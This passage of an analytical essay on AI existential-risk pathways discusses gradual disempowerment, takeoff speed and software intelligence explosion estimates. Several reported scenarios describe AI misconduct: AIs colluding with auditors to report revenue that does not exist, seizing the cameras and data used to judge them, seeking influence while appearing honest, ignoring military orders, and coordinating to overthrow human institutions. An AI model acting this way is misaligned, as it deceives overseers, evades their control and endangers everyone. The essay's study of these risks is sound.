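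A remedy in one area can also leave people more exposed in another. A government that restricts AI-generated propaganda gains more power over what citizens can say and hear. If voters respond by making more decisions directly, policy becomes more vulnerable to whatever is manipulating public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because each solution relies more on an institution that is itself under pressure.

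No AI has to plan any of this. People hand over control to AI because it helps them compete, as in earlier scenarios by the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. A country that refuses to give up control could keep its institutions working better and still lose power to countries that hand it over.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. The starting point may matter less than whether culture, the economy or the state stays strong enough to correct the other two.

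### A state that lives on AI profits

A government's budget shows how one of these loops could work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from people's wages and spending, and $20 from company profits. If it neglects schools and hospitals so badly that people become 10% less productive, it loses about $8 of every $100.

AI then replaces most workers. The government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, as many people would recommend, and at first this works well. But $90 of every $100 the government collects comes from AI profits and $10 from people. The same neglect now costs the government $1, while a 10% fall in AI profits costs it $9.

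The government now has a much stronger financial reason to approve a data center than to repair a school. Citizens have lost their economic leverage over it because they have no jobs from which to strike and pay few taxes that they could withhold, and their dependence on its payments has given it leverage over them. AI companies can use their importance to the budget to win rules that speed up automation, which further reduces the share of revenue that comes from citizens and repeats the cycle.

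Elections could interrupt this loop at any point. Nearly every voter would receive the payments, so a party that proposed to cut them would probably lose. The loop becomes dangerous only if voting also loses its influence, perhaps because AI has made propaganda more effective or protest easier to suppress.

Rentier states provide some evidence that the danger is real. Norway has remained a stable democracy since it discovered oil, but it was already democratic, and it still taxes wages and needs workers. We don't yet know what happens when a state needs almost nothing from its people, because no country has been in that position.

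### Owners and voters might still be in charge

Even if nobody needs human labor, some people will still own companies and hold office. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post criticizing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this would keep at least some humans in control as long as AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what the people in charge of it want.

If AI did all the work, income would go to the people who own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition between copies would push those wages down toward the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which culture sells. The heads of the leading states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to agree to change course. The post's author guesses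 that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In the comments, one of the paper's authors replies that formal ownership can outlast real control. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in those duties and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say. Similarly, an AI that works for a ministry might serve the ministry's interests rather than the minister's. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on investments has no other income if those disappear.

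Another commenter points out that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed, and later monarchs gave up power knowing this. If this is the right comparison, people who own and govern things would fight to keep control, and the process would be much more visible than the word "gradual" suggests.

Part of the disagreement is about what an aligned AI would do. An AI could follow every instruction from its company and still help drive a race that all the companies would like to stop. An AI that protected its users' long-term interests would warn them about the race and help negotiate an end to it, but customers might prefer an AI that flattered them.

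The objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power. It is much less reassuring for people outside a small elite because, even on the post's account, economic power could become highly concentrated among people. A small group could end up with the kind of control a coup would give it, without anyone having seized power. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the control was permanent and how the group used it.

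### People might resist

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes things worse, and treat the public as passive. People have often organized to resist new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has pushed aside. The outcome could vary between countries, since some have stronger protections for workers or tighter control over companies.

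The criticism is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest. They expect AI-assisted police to make protest less effective, however. Resistance mostly fails in both accounts, and neither gives much evidence that it would fail.

In Jedlička's view, resistance could stop AI development, but it could also turn violent, or fail and leave those in power stronger than before. The screenwriters could strike because studios still needed them, so workers' resistance is likely to be most effective before AI has replaced much of their work.

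### Harm without a harmful answer

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes a narrower claim about accumulation, that a series of AI outputs can be harmful even if each one is acceptable. This claim doesn't require a prediction about civilization. The paper's Trajectory Neglect Thesis is that safety assessments focused on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents underestimate harms that depend on a history of use.

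In one hypothetical case, a person keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many conversations, the assistant learns which explanations this person accepts and offers more of them, until the person finds it harder to consider others. A reviewer who read any single reply would find nothing wrong with it.

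*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a similar process mathematically. Let ε be the share of influence that an adviser has over what happens next. The next state of the world is then drawn from the mixture

(1 − ε) × (what the person would do alone) + ε × (what the advice leads to).

Importantly, ε can grow. Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may find that they are usually right, stop checking them, and a year later be unable to find the way without help. As an invented example, if each good suggestion removed 2% of the person's remaining independence, ε would rise from zero to about 87% after 100 suggestions, even though the person's goals stayed the same. The model leaves out people who learn from advice, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a different route.

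Li and colleagues don't argue that accumulated harms are as severe as existential threats. Repetition can also teach people things, and the studies they cite, which lasted between one and four weeks, had mixed results. In one, people felt less lonely after using AI companions, while in another, an overly agreeable AI left people less satisfied with human company. They show that a clean record on individual answers is poor evidence about the effects of years of use, but they don't show that such use is harming society.

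*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that competition could turn AI's effects on individuals into effects on society. If people working with AI produce results that reflect their values poorly, but work faster than people working alone, that kind of work could spread through the economy.

### Whether anyone could test these accounts

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative account is too complex to be useful, because nobody can follow thousands of small effects and predict their sum. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, since the simpler paperclip story leaves out how AI interacts with real institutions. A more realistic account would lead researchers to look for thresholds and early warning signs, and to simulate how harms combine.

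A realistic theory isn't necessarily testable, however, because a theory with enough feedback loops can fit almost any outcome. If a decade passes calmly, supporters can say that society hasn't reached the threshold yet, and they can take a crisis as a sign that it has. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build the necessary models and check them against historical data. The decisive route is also hard to test, because nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see whether it would.

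It helps to split the path to catastrophe into steps, each of which could fail to happen. The flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* goes from greater capability to wider use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for some of the steps in their argument, including labor's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Their account implies that governments will become less responsive to citizens as they depend less on citizens' work. If labor's share fell steeply for ten years in several democracies and voters there kept as much influence over policy as before, that would be good evidence against their account.

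## How takeoff speed decides which route is open

Gradual disempowerment takes time because companies, ministries and households hand over their work to AI one decision at a time. A takeover by one system requires a lead that lasts long enough to use. If takeoff lasts only a few months, the first developer to reach superhuman AI may be well ahead before a second developer does, and few customers will have had time to rebuild their businesses around AI. If it lasts ten years, rivals can keep up by copying, hiring and buying, and AI will be running much of the economy before any one system could overcome all opposition.

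On this reasoning, a fast takeoff opens the decisive route and a slow one opens the accumulative route. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it assumes a fixed relation between how fast AI's abilities grow and how fast AI spreads through the economy and rivals copy one another. Most exceptions occur when that relation doesn't hold.

### Capability speed and diffusion speed

The accumulative route depends much more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, than on how quickly the best system improves, because a model that nobody uses can't weaken a bank or replace a civil servant.

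Even smooth progress in capability can be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The post describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

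Employers may not yet be using AI for all the work it can do, because adoption and construction take time. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, smartphones took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data center takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. If AI spread like smartphones while its abilities grew as in Davidson's model, and a tenth of employers were already using it for skilled work at the start, about half would be using it when the first significantly superhuman systems arrived, so both routes would be open at once.

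The two speeds could also differ much more. A company might reach superintelligence internally while most offices still used last year's chatbots. Or AI might stop improving while adoption continued for decades. The erosion in Kasirzadeh's scenario could then go on without a takeoff, because propaganda, surveillance and fragile markets don't require superhuman machines. But gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace most workers, so an early enough halt in progress would prevent it.

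Diffusion is also harder to predict than a single adoption curve suggests. Jedlička expects it to run at different speeds in different countries, and sometimes to reverse. Diffusion depends partly on what people expect. Depositors who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, expectations of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A fast takeoff might therefore begin in a world that had already restricted AI, or had rushed to adopt it for fear of being left behind.

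### How much a lead is worth

The value of a developer's one-year lead depends on how much happens in a year. Clarke and Martin describe two extremes. If AI speeds up research so much that one year brings a century of progress at today's pace, a one-year lead is equivalent to a hundred-year lead now, which would surely be decisive. If everything speeds up equally, including the ways rivals copy one another, the lead is worth no more than it is today.

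A simple formula connects the extremes. Let D be the number of years that rivals currently need to catch up with a new development. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up the leader's research, and c the factor by which it speeds up catching up. Rivals then need D ÷ c years, and during that time the leader makes progress worth

D × s ÷ c

years at today's pace. With D = 1 and s = 100, the lead is worth 100 years if catching up takes as long as it does now, 10 years if it becomes ten times as fast, and one year if it becomes 100 times as fast.

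Copying may well speed up less than research does, because spying, job offers and licensing deals depend on human institutions that AI might not speed up much. Clarke and Martin therefore expect a faster takeoff to make a single dominant system more likely, though they consider the size of the effect highly uncertain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a lead could be decisive even in a fairly slow takeoff. Kokotajlo noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete about a decade later, once navies had iron-hulled steamships, and thought that a country 30 years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have conquered them. If takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and a company that kept its discoveries secret could apparently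 extend its lead.

Kokotajlo later withdrew this last step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one company has 200 secret ideas, its rival has 100, and both totals double every year. After three years they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival is still one year behind.

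The lead would probably shrink as research speeds up, because a company gets most of its ideas from public research that its rivals can also use. Suppose a company is 30 ideas ahead. That is a three-year lead when the whole field produces 10 ideas a year, but less than four months when it produces 100. The lead needed for world domination also falls, from 30 years to three, so the company still has only a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concludes that holding a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

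Kokotajlo hasn't entirely given up the conclusion. If one company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough. The company wouldn't have to defeat the United States in a war if it could gain control of the government through lobbying and political campaigns. He says Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a smaller entity such as a company could.

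Part of the disagreement is about how large an advantage the leader would need, which nobody knows. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggests an upper limit of just over half of world output, since an AI that controlled that much could probably win by ordinary military force. A much smaller advantage could be enough if the AI were extremely persuasive or found a serious weakness in a government's defenses.

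### How quickly rivals copy now

Competitors have recently been closing gaps within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a model that rivaled the best American ones despite a severe shortage of computing power, and an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point says that other Chinese developers used its innovations to release competitive models within months. Companies can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges to distill its Claude models. By June, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the cost.

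This is evidence against a long lead in released models. It is weaker evidence about the models that matter most for the decisive route, because distillation requires access, and rivals cannot query a developer's best system if it stays inside the company. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily shut off two of its most capable models for all customers.

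Hardware is harder to copy than ideas. The Modern War Institute argues that if everyone can use the same ideas, competition shifts to who has the physical infrastructure and skilled people to act on them. In the formula above, c might be high for an algorithm and close to 1 for a chip factory.

### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two catastrophes that could follow a takeoff slow enough for wide deployment. Christiano expects wide deployment to become less likely as takeoff gets faster, and thinks the same basic problems would then arise inside one AI lab.

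The first catastrophe comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and see which work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make a good leader is much harder by trial and error, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help worked. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps more with tasks whose results are easy to measure.

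Institutions then get steadily better at the wrong things. Police forces reduce reported crime, eventually by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but eventually their advisers only persuade them that they are changing it. People fix some of these problems by choosing better measures, but the system grows so complicated that they need AI to do the fixing, and that AI also pursues something measurable.

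In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. The outcome is much like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the cause is different. Institutions may still be trying to serve people, but fail because their measures of success no longer track people's interests. If Christiano is right, official statistics would be a poor way to detect this.

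### The production web

Andrew Critch describes another slow catastrophe, the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers by analyzing a company's accounts, messages and working relationships. Managers then let the software direct their staff as well, and companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading with one another. Together with new factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a network that can run without outside help. One company develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired their workers with generous packages and replaced them with software and robots.

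At first this looks like a great success. Each company is roughly trying to maximize production in its industry, and goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawyers struggle to prove any harm, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people can no longer survive.

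Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends toward the same result whoever carries out each step. Friends walking to a restaurant are a harmless example, since different people lead at different times and anyone who wanders off comes back. On this view, shutting down or fixing one company would achieve little, because competition would push another to take its place.

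The hardest part to believe is that governments would fail for so long. Factories and water use are easy to see, and states have taken control of whole industries in wartime. Critch answers that a shutdown would eventually require a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. That could be true late in the scenario, but governments would still have many milder options earlier on.

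Anyone who proposes a slow scenario has to explain why people would keep deploying AI for years while problems accumulate, perhaps including warning shots (limited accidents that show a danger before it becomes catastrophic). A fast scenario needs only one or two bad decisions, but its proponents have to explain how an AI could defeat the world starting from almost nothing. In a slow scenario, people have already put AIs in charge of factories, police forces and companies, so the AIs need much less ability to take over.

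### Seven scenarios compared

Critch and Christiano wrote five of the seven scenarios that Clarke and Martin compare. One of these, the flash economy, is Critch's fast version of his production web. Developers share a breakthrough before any one of them can monopolize it, so several systems become superintelligent within months. The systems then divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves. Many people get free housing and food during the first year, but by the second year they can no longer oppose the systems.

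In another of Christiano's stories, people train AIs to produce results that look good to human judges. A factory's AI colludes with the AIs that audit it and reports revenue that doesn't exist. Fixing that problem and many like it makes people feel safe, until the AIs take control of the cameras and data that people use to judge the AIs' results.

Clarke and Martin also sort the scenarios by what goes wrong with the AIs' goals. Either developers train an AI toward a bad goal and it learns that goal, or it learns a different goal from the one they were training it toward. The last column of the table shows which of the two routes each scenario fits.

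| Scenario | How fast AI improves | Who ends up in control | What goes wrong with the goals | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Very fast | One AI | Either | Decisive |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Very fast, over months | Several AIs | Bad goal: maximize production | Fits neither well |
| Getting what people can measure (Christiano) | Slowly | Many AIs | Bad goal: whatever is easy to measure | Accumulative |
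| AIs that control their own evidence (Christiano) | Slowly | Many AIs | Bad goal: look good to human judges | Accumulative, with a violent end |
| Production web (Critch) | Slowly | Many AIs | Bad goal: maximize production | Accumulative |
| Influence-seeking AIs (Christiano) | Slowly | Many AIs | AIs learn to seek influence | Mixed |
| One AI pulls ahead (Kokotajlo) | Slowly | One AI | Either | Decisive |

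Takeoff speed alone doesn't decide the route. If it did, both fast scenarios would be decisive and all five slow ones accumulative, but the flash economy, the influence-seeking AIs and Kokotajlo's scenario are exceptions.

### Slow progress that ends with one winner

In Kokotajlo's scenario, companies deploy many capable AIs across the economy, and each AI has some reason to behave because the others and the authorities are watching. Then one of them buys more computing hardware and works harder at improving itself. This speeds up its research and widens its lead until it can defeat all opposition. The world has already changed a great deal by then, but one system can still cause the catastrophe.

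Sytsma has modeled a similar process, although the competitors in the model are two economies and the prize is economic dominance, which may or may not bring military control. The model follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. Gaps in quality and use may close on their own as technology spreads, but each can also widen the other. As long as hardware is plentiful, a small lead keeps growing if

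β × ρ > a × b.

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the leader's AI, for example by providing data to learn from, and ρ is how strongly better AI leads to wider use. a and b are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If a and b are both 0.2, the lead grows whenever β and ρ, which range from 0 to 1, are both above 0.2. So wide deployment, which seems to belong to the accumulative route, can produce a single winner without any sudden jump in capability.

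In the simulations, the loop between use and quality rarely produced a large income gap by itself. In about half of 4,000 runs with varied assumptions, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those 2,024 runs, 96% included an intelligence explosion, which in this model means that a lead in AI quality makes itself grow. In another 80, the leader kept its advantage by spending its extra income on hardware. The loop alone produced the gap in only two runs, because leaders usually ran short of hardware before the gap grew that large.

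Where investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from three months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap only from 46% to 62%.

These percentages depend mostly on how likely an intelligence explosion is, which Sytsma assumed, so they are not forecasts. One number in the model determines whether an explosion happens. Sytsma drew it uniformly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, and every value above zero produces an explosion, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs (62.5%) were expected to have one. Roughly three-quarters of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. Sytsma also assumed that AI does what its owners want, so the winner is a country rather than an AI.

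Without an explosion, the follower has a better chance to respond. Sytsma simulated a follower that restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion once the leader is five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs without an explosion and 6% of the runs with one.

### Many systems that fail together

Christiano's second catastrophe begins with the same wide deployment as the first but ends suddenly. Training tries out huge numbers of behaviors and keeps the ones that score well. An AI that wants influence will score well, because doing its job is a good way to get more influence. Testing for AIs that seem honest and helpful may only reward the ones best at seeming so. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs, but he thinks it very plausibly would by default.

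In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a bang", influence-seeking AIs make themselves useful for years. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people deal with it. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The AIs then have less reason to cooperate with human institutions and more reason to prepare for what follows a collapse. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few systems in unfamiliar conditions, where they misbehave. Their misbehavior makes conditions stranger for other systems, and the failures spread. Christiano says such a collapse differs from an ordinary accident because it leaves behind many capable, influence-seeking AIs that people can't get rid of.

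A catastrophe could also happen quietly. Generals might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They would try to respond through other automated systems, which would have the same problem.

This catastrophe meets the definition of the accumulative route because nobody planned it in advance and no single AI could have caused it. But Kokotajlo, who in 2021 considered a version of it the most plausible path to disaster, regards "correlated automation failure" as a euphemism. He imagines powerful AIs deciding that it is time to join together and overthrow the existing order, whereas a commenter had pictured something closer to electricity and transport malfunctioning. The two would look alike for the first few days but need different remedies. Backup systems and manual controls help against a cascade of breakdowns, but a coalition of AIs would try to disable them. If the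 coalition's members were copies with a shared goal, this scenario would be close to the decisive route.

Each route can also make the other more likely at earlier stages. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI can weaken an institution's protection against a catastrophe, and that the disruption from a catastrophe can speed up disempowerment. For instance, a government that lost its power grid to an attack might give AI emergency control of the repaired grid and never take it back. The decisive route can therefore stay open in a slow takeoff, because society may have already handed over its factories and weapons by the time a superintelligence arrives.

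### What researchers have expected

The survey that Clarke and Martin cite was an early attempt to find out which of these scenarios specialists consider likely. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran it in August 2020 and published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in 2021. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. On average, the respondents gave Christiano's two catastrophes, which involve many AIs, about twice as much combined weight as a takeover by a single superintelligence.

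The published figures are inconsistent. In the summary by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, each of the five named scenarios has an average between 15% and 18%. War and misuse are two of the five, so together they should total at least 30%, but Clarke and Martin report 26%.

The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the five. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6. Asked about their earlier views, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett caution that these people may just have decided that something else was likely to happen first, rather than become more skeptical of a fast takeoff.

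Later surveys don't provide a clear update. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) notes a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible, and reports that those least familiar with AI safety worry least about catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and, tied at 21.6%, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities. These categories describe kinds of harm, not how many systems cause them. A cyberattack, for example, could come from one superintelligence, or it could bring down a society that thousands of ordinary products had already weakened.

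## How fast AI progress is accelerating

In Sytsma's simulations, one side usually pulled far ahead only if AI progress sped up further progress, and Sytsma had to assume how likely that was. A developer whose AI kept speeding up its own improvement could turn a small lead into a large one before rivals caught up, so the chance of a catastrophe from one powerful system depends heavily on whether this can happen.

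In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Software here means everything except computing power, including a model's design, the way it learns and the data it learns from. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, that slow chip production wouldn't prevent runaway AI progress if better software alone could drive it. They are responding to skeptics, who often argue that AI progress can't run away because chips take so long to develop and manufacture.

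### A model of AI improving AI

Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of such an explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company. They suppose that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labor. They also assume that its computing power stays fixed from then on. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, which helps them improve the software further.

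Four numbers determine how fast this loop runs. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Input | What it measures | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | How much faster software improves once AI does all the research | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research (r) | How many times software doubles when total research effort doubles | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit | How much more efficient software can become before improvement stops | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |
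| Returns to parallel work (p) | How many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers duplicate one another's work and must share computing power for experiments. In one of the paper's estimates, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together these give a speed-up of about 15.

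After the initial jump, r determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. With p at 0.3, an r of 2 shortens every doubling by about 10%, and an r of 0.7 lengthens it by about 9%.

Suppose software has been doubling every three months, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and automation makes it improve eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about 11 days. Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as good. If r stayed at 2, they would take about 75 days, and the next doubling would take four days. If r stayed at 0.7, they would take about 176 days, and the next would take four weeks. At the old pace, ten doublings would take two and a half years. Even if progress were slowing down, it could therefore still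 be much faster than anything people have dealt with before.

In the full model, r falls as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, after about two orders of magnitude of improvement, so acceleration doesn't last long.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into one year. In about 40%, three years of progress fit into four months, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress fit into one year. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless somebody discovers a radically different way to build AI.

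The 60% figure depends little on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from computing power, so software alone has to deliver six years' worth of improvement in one year to produce three years of overall progress. Their range for the initial speed-up gives equal weight to each doubling between 2 and 32, which puts about 60% of it above six. Assuming that the pace jumped once and then stayed constant would therefore give nearly the same answer. The loop matters more for fitting three years of progress into four months. With a constant pace, only about 21% of runs would do that, roughly half the model's figure.

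### How much of the model is judgment

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. Their estimate of r shows why. It starts from 1.4, a figure based on computer vision research. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because nobody could try new ideas on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements get harder to find. If they had subtracted 0.8 in the last step instead of 0.5, their median would have been 0.9, and progress would typically have slowed from the start.

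The distance to the limit is even less certain. They guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and that the brain is far from the best possible learner. Together, these two gaps come to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, much more than any improvement on record. The biggest they cite is two orders of magnitude over three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

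The estimate of the initial speed-up relies partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers for overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and earlier evidence that people answer such questions badly.

Experiments have also become harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by about 20% in early 2025. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The programmers AI helps most may be the ones who refuse, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. Anthropic's engineers were producing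 eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to avoid these problems by measuring how quickly the models themselves were improving. From mid-August to late October 2026, a small team worked inside Anthropic, putting in the hours of two to three people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

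The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

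The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Adding newer, unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. One such factor may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four industry-wide measures. The pattern that fit best was a jump when reasoning models appeared, after which they improved two to three times as fast as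 other models. If a new training method caused much of the acceleration, progress could slow again once developers had exhausted its benefits.

METR's result can be roughly compared with the initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model. Suppose again that half of earlier progress came from computing power, and that this half continued at its old rate. Software must then have improved 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused only 80% of the extra speed, it would still have made software improve about 2.4 times as fast. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, so it was still short of full automation, for which the model's lowest estimate is a speed-up of 2 times. That estimate therefore looks too low, unless today's tools are using up the easiest improvements before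 full automation arrives.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models from July posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

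### Whether computing power will hold progress back

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and hiring more of them doesn't provide any. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, labor can partly make up for the shortage. Researchers who think 100 times as fast make progress ten times as fast on the same machines, perhaps because they choose better experiments, run smaller ones and lose fewer to bugs. But if every useful discovery needs a fixed amount of computation, faster researchers will mostly wait for results. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would continue after algorithms had improved tenfold.

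Interviews with AI researchers for the forecast *AI 2027* suggest that AI progress depends only partly on computing power. The researchers thought that with a tenth of their computing power, they would make progress about 40% more slowly. They would expect a 90% slowdown if progress depended on computing power alone.

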